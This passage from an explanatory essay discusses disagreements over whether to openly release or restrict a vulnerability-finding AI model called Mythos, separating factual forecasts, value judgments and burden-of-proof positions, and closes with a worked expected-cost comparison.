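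Factual disputes remain even after the term is replaced with a specific definition. Schneier expects the number of known vulnerabilities to keep rising as AI gets better at finding them, then to fall as AI runs out of vulnerabilities to find. He says no one knows how high the peak will be, when it will come or how fast the number will fall afterward. People who agree to look five years ahead can still disagree about all three, and after five years they will be able to see whose predictions were closer.

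Other disputes would continue even if everyone had the same forecast. Wiblin said he was deeply uncomfortable with any company or government having unrestricted access to Mythos, including ones he might like. Lambert wrote in April that relying on one private company for the security of essential infrastructure could not last. Both dislike concentrated power, but an open release would also give criminals the model, and the two may disagree about how much that matters. Alexander would accept large hacking losses to preserve a chance that ordinary people can own their AI. Breach counts can help estimate how much this independence would cost, perhaps $6 million or $106 million a year in the invented country, but not whether it is worth that much.

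The burden of proof is a separate matter, because people who share forecasts and values can still differ about what to do while evidence is lacking. The signatories of the July letter would wait for demonstrated harm before restricting a model, while Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel would wait for evidence of manageable risk before opening one. Mowshowitz placed the burden on people who said that older models could do what Mythos did, and challenged them to find new flaws of the same quality on a similar budget. That was fair, since they could have run the test for tens of thousands of dollars. It is far less reasonable to demand proof that a model will, or will never, contribute to a blackout.

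When no such test exists, it helps to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that withholding a safe model would cost society $30 million and releasing a dangerous one would cost $120 million. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, release has the lower expected cost when

120p < 30(1 − p)

which means when p is below 20 percent. Someone who insists on demonstrated harm would release the model even at 40 percent, and someone who insists on demonstrated safety would withhold it even at 5 percent. Both would be accepting a higher expected cost than they need to. They may still argue about the $30 million and the $120 million, but those are disagreements about facts and values, and evidence can narrow at least the factual part.
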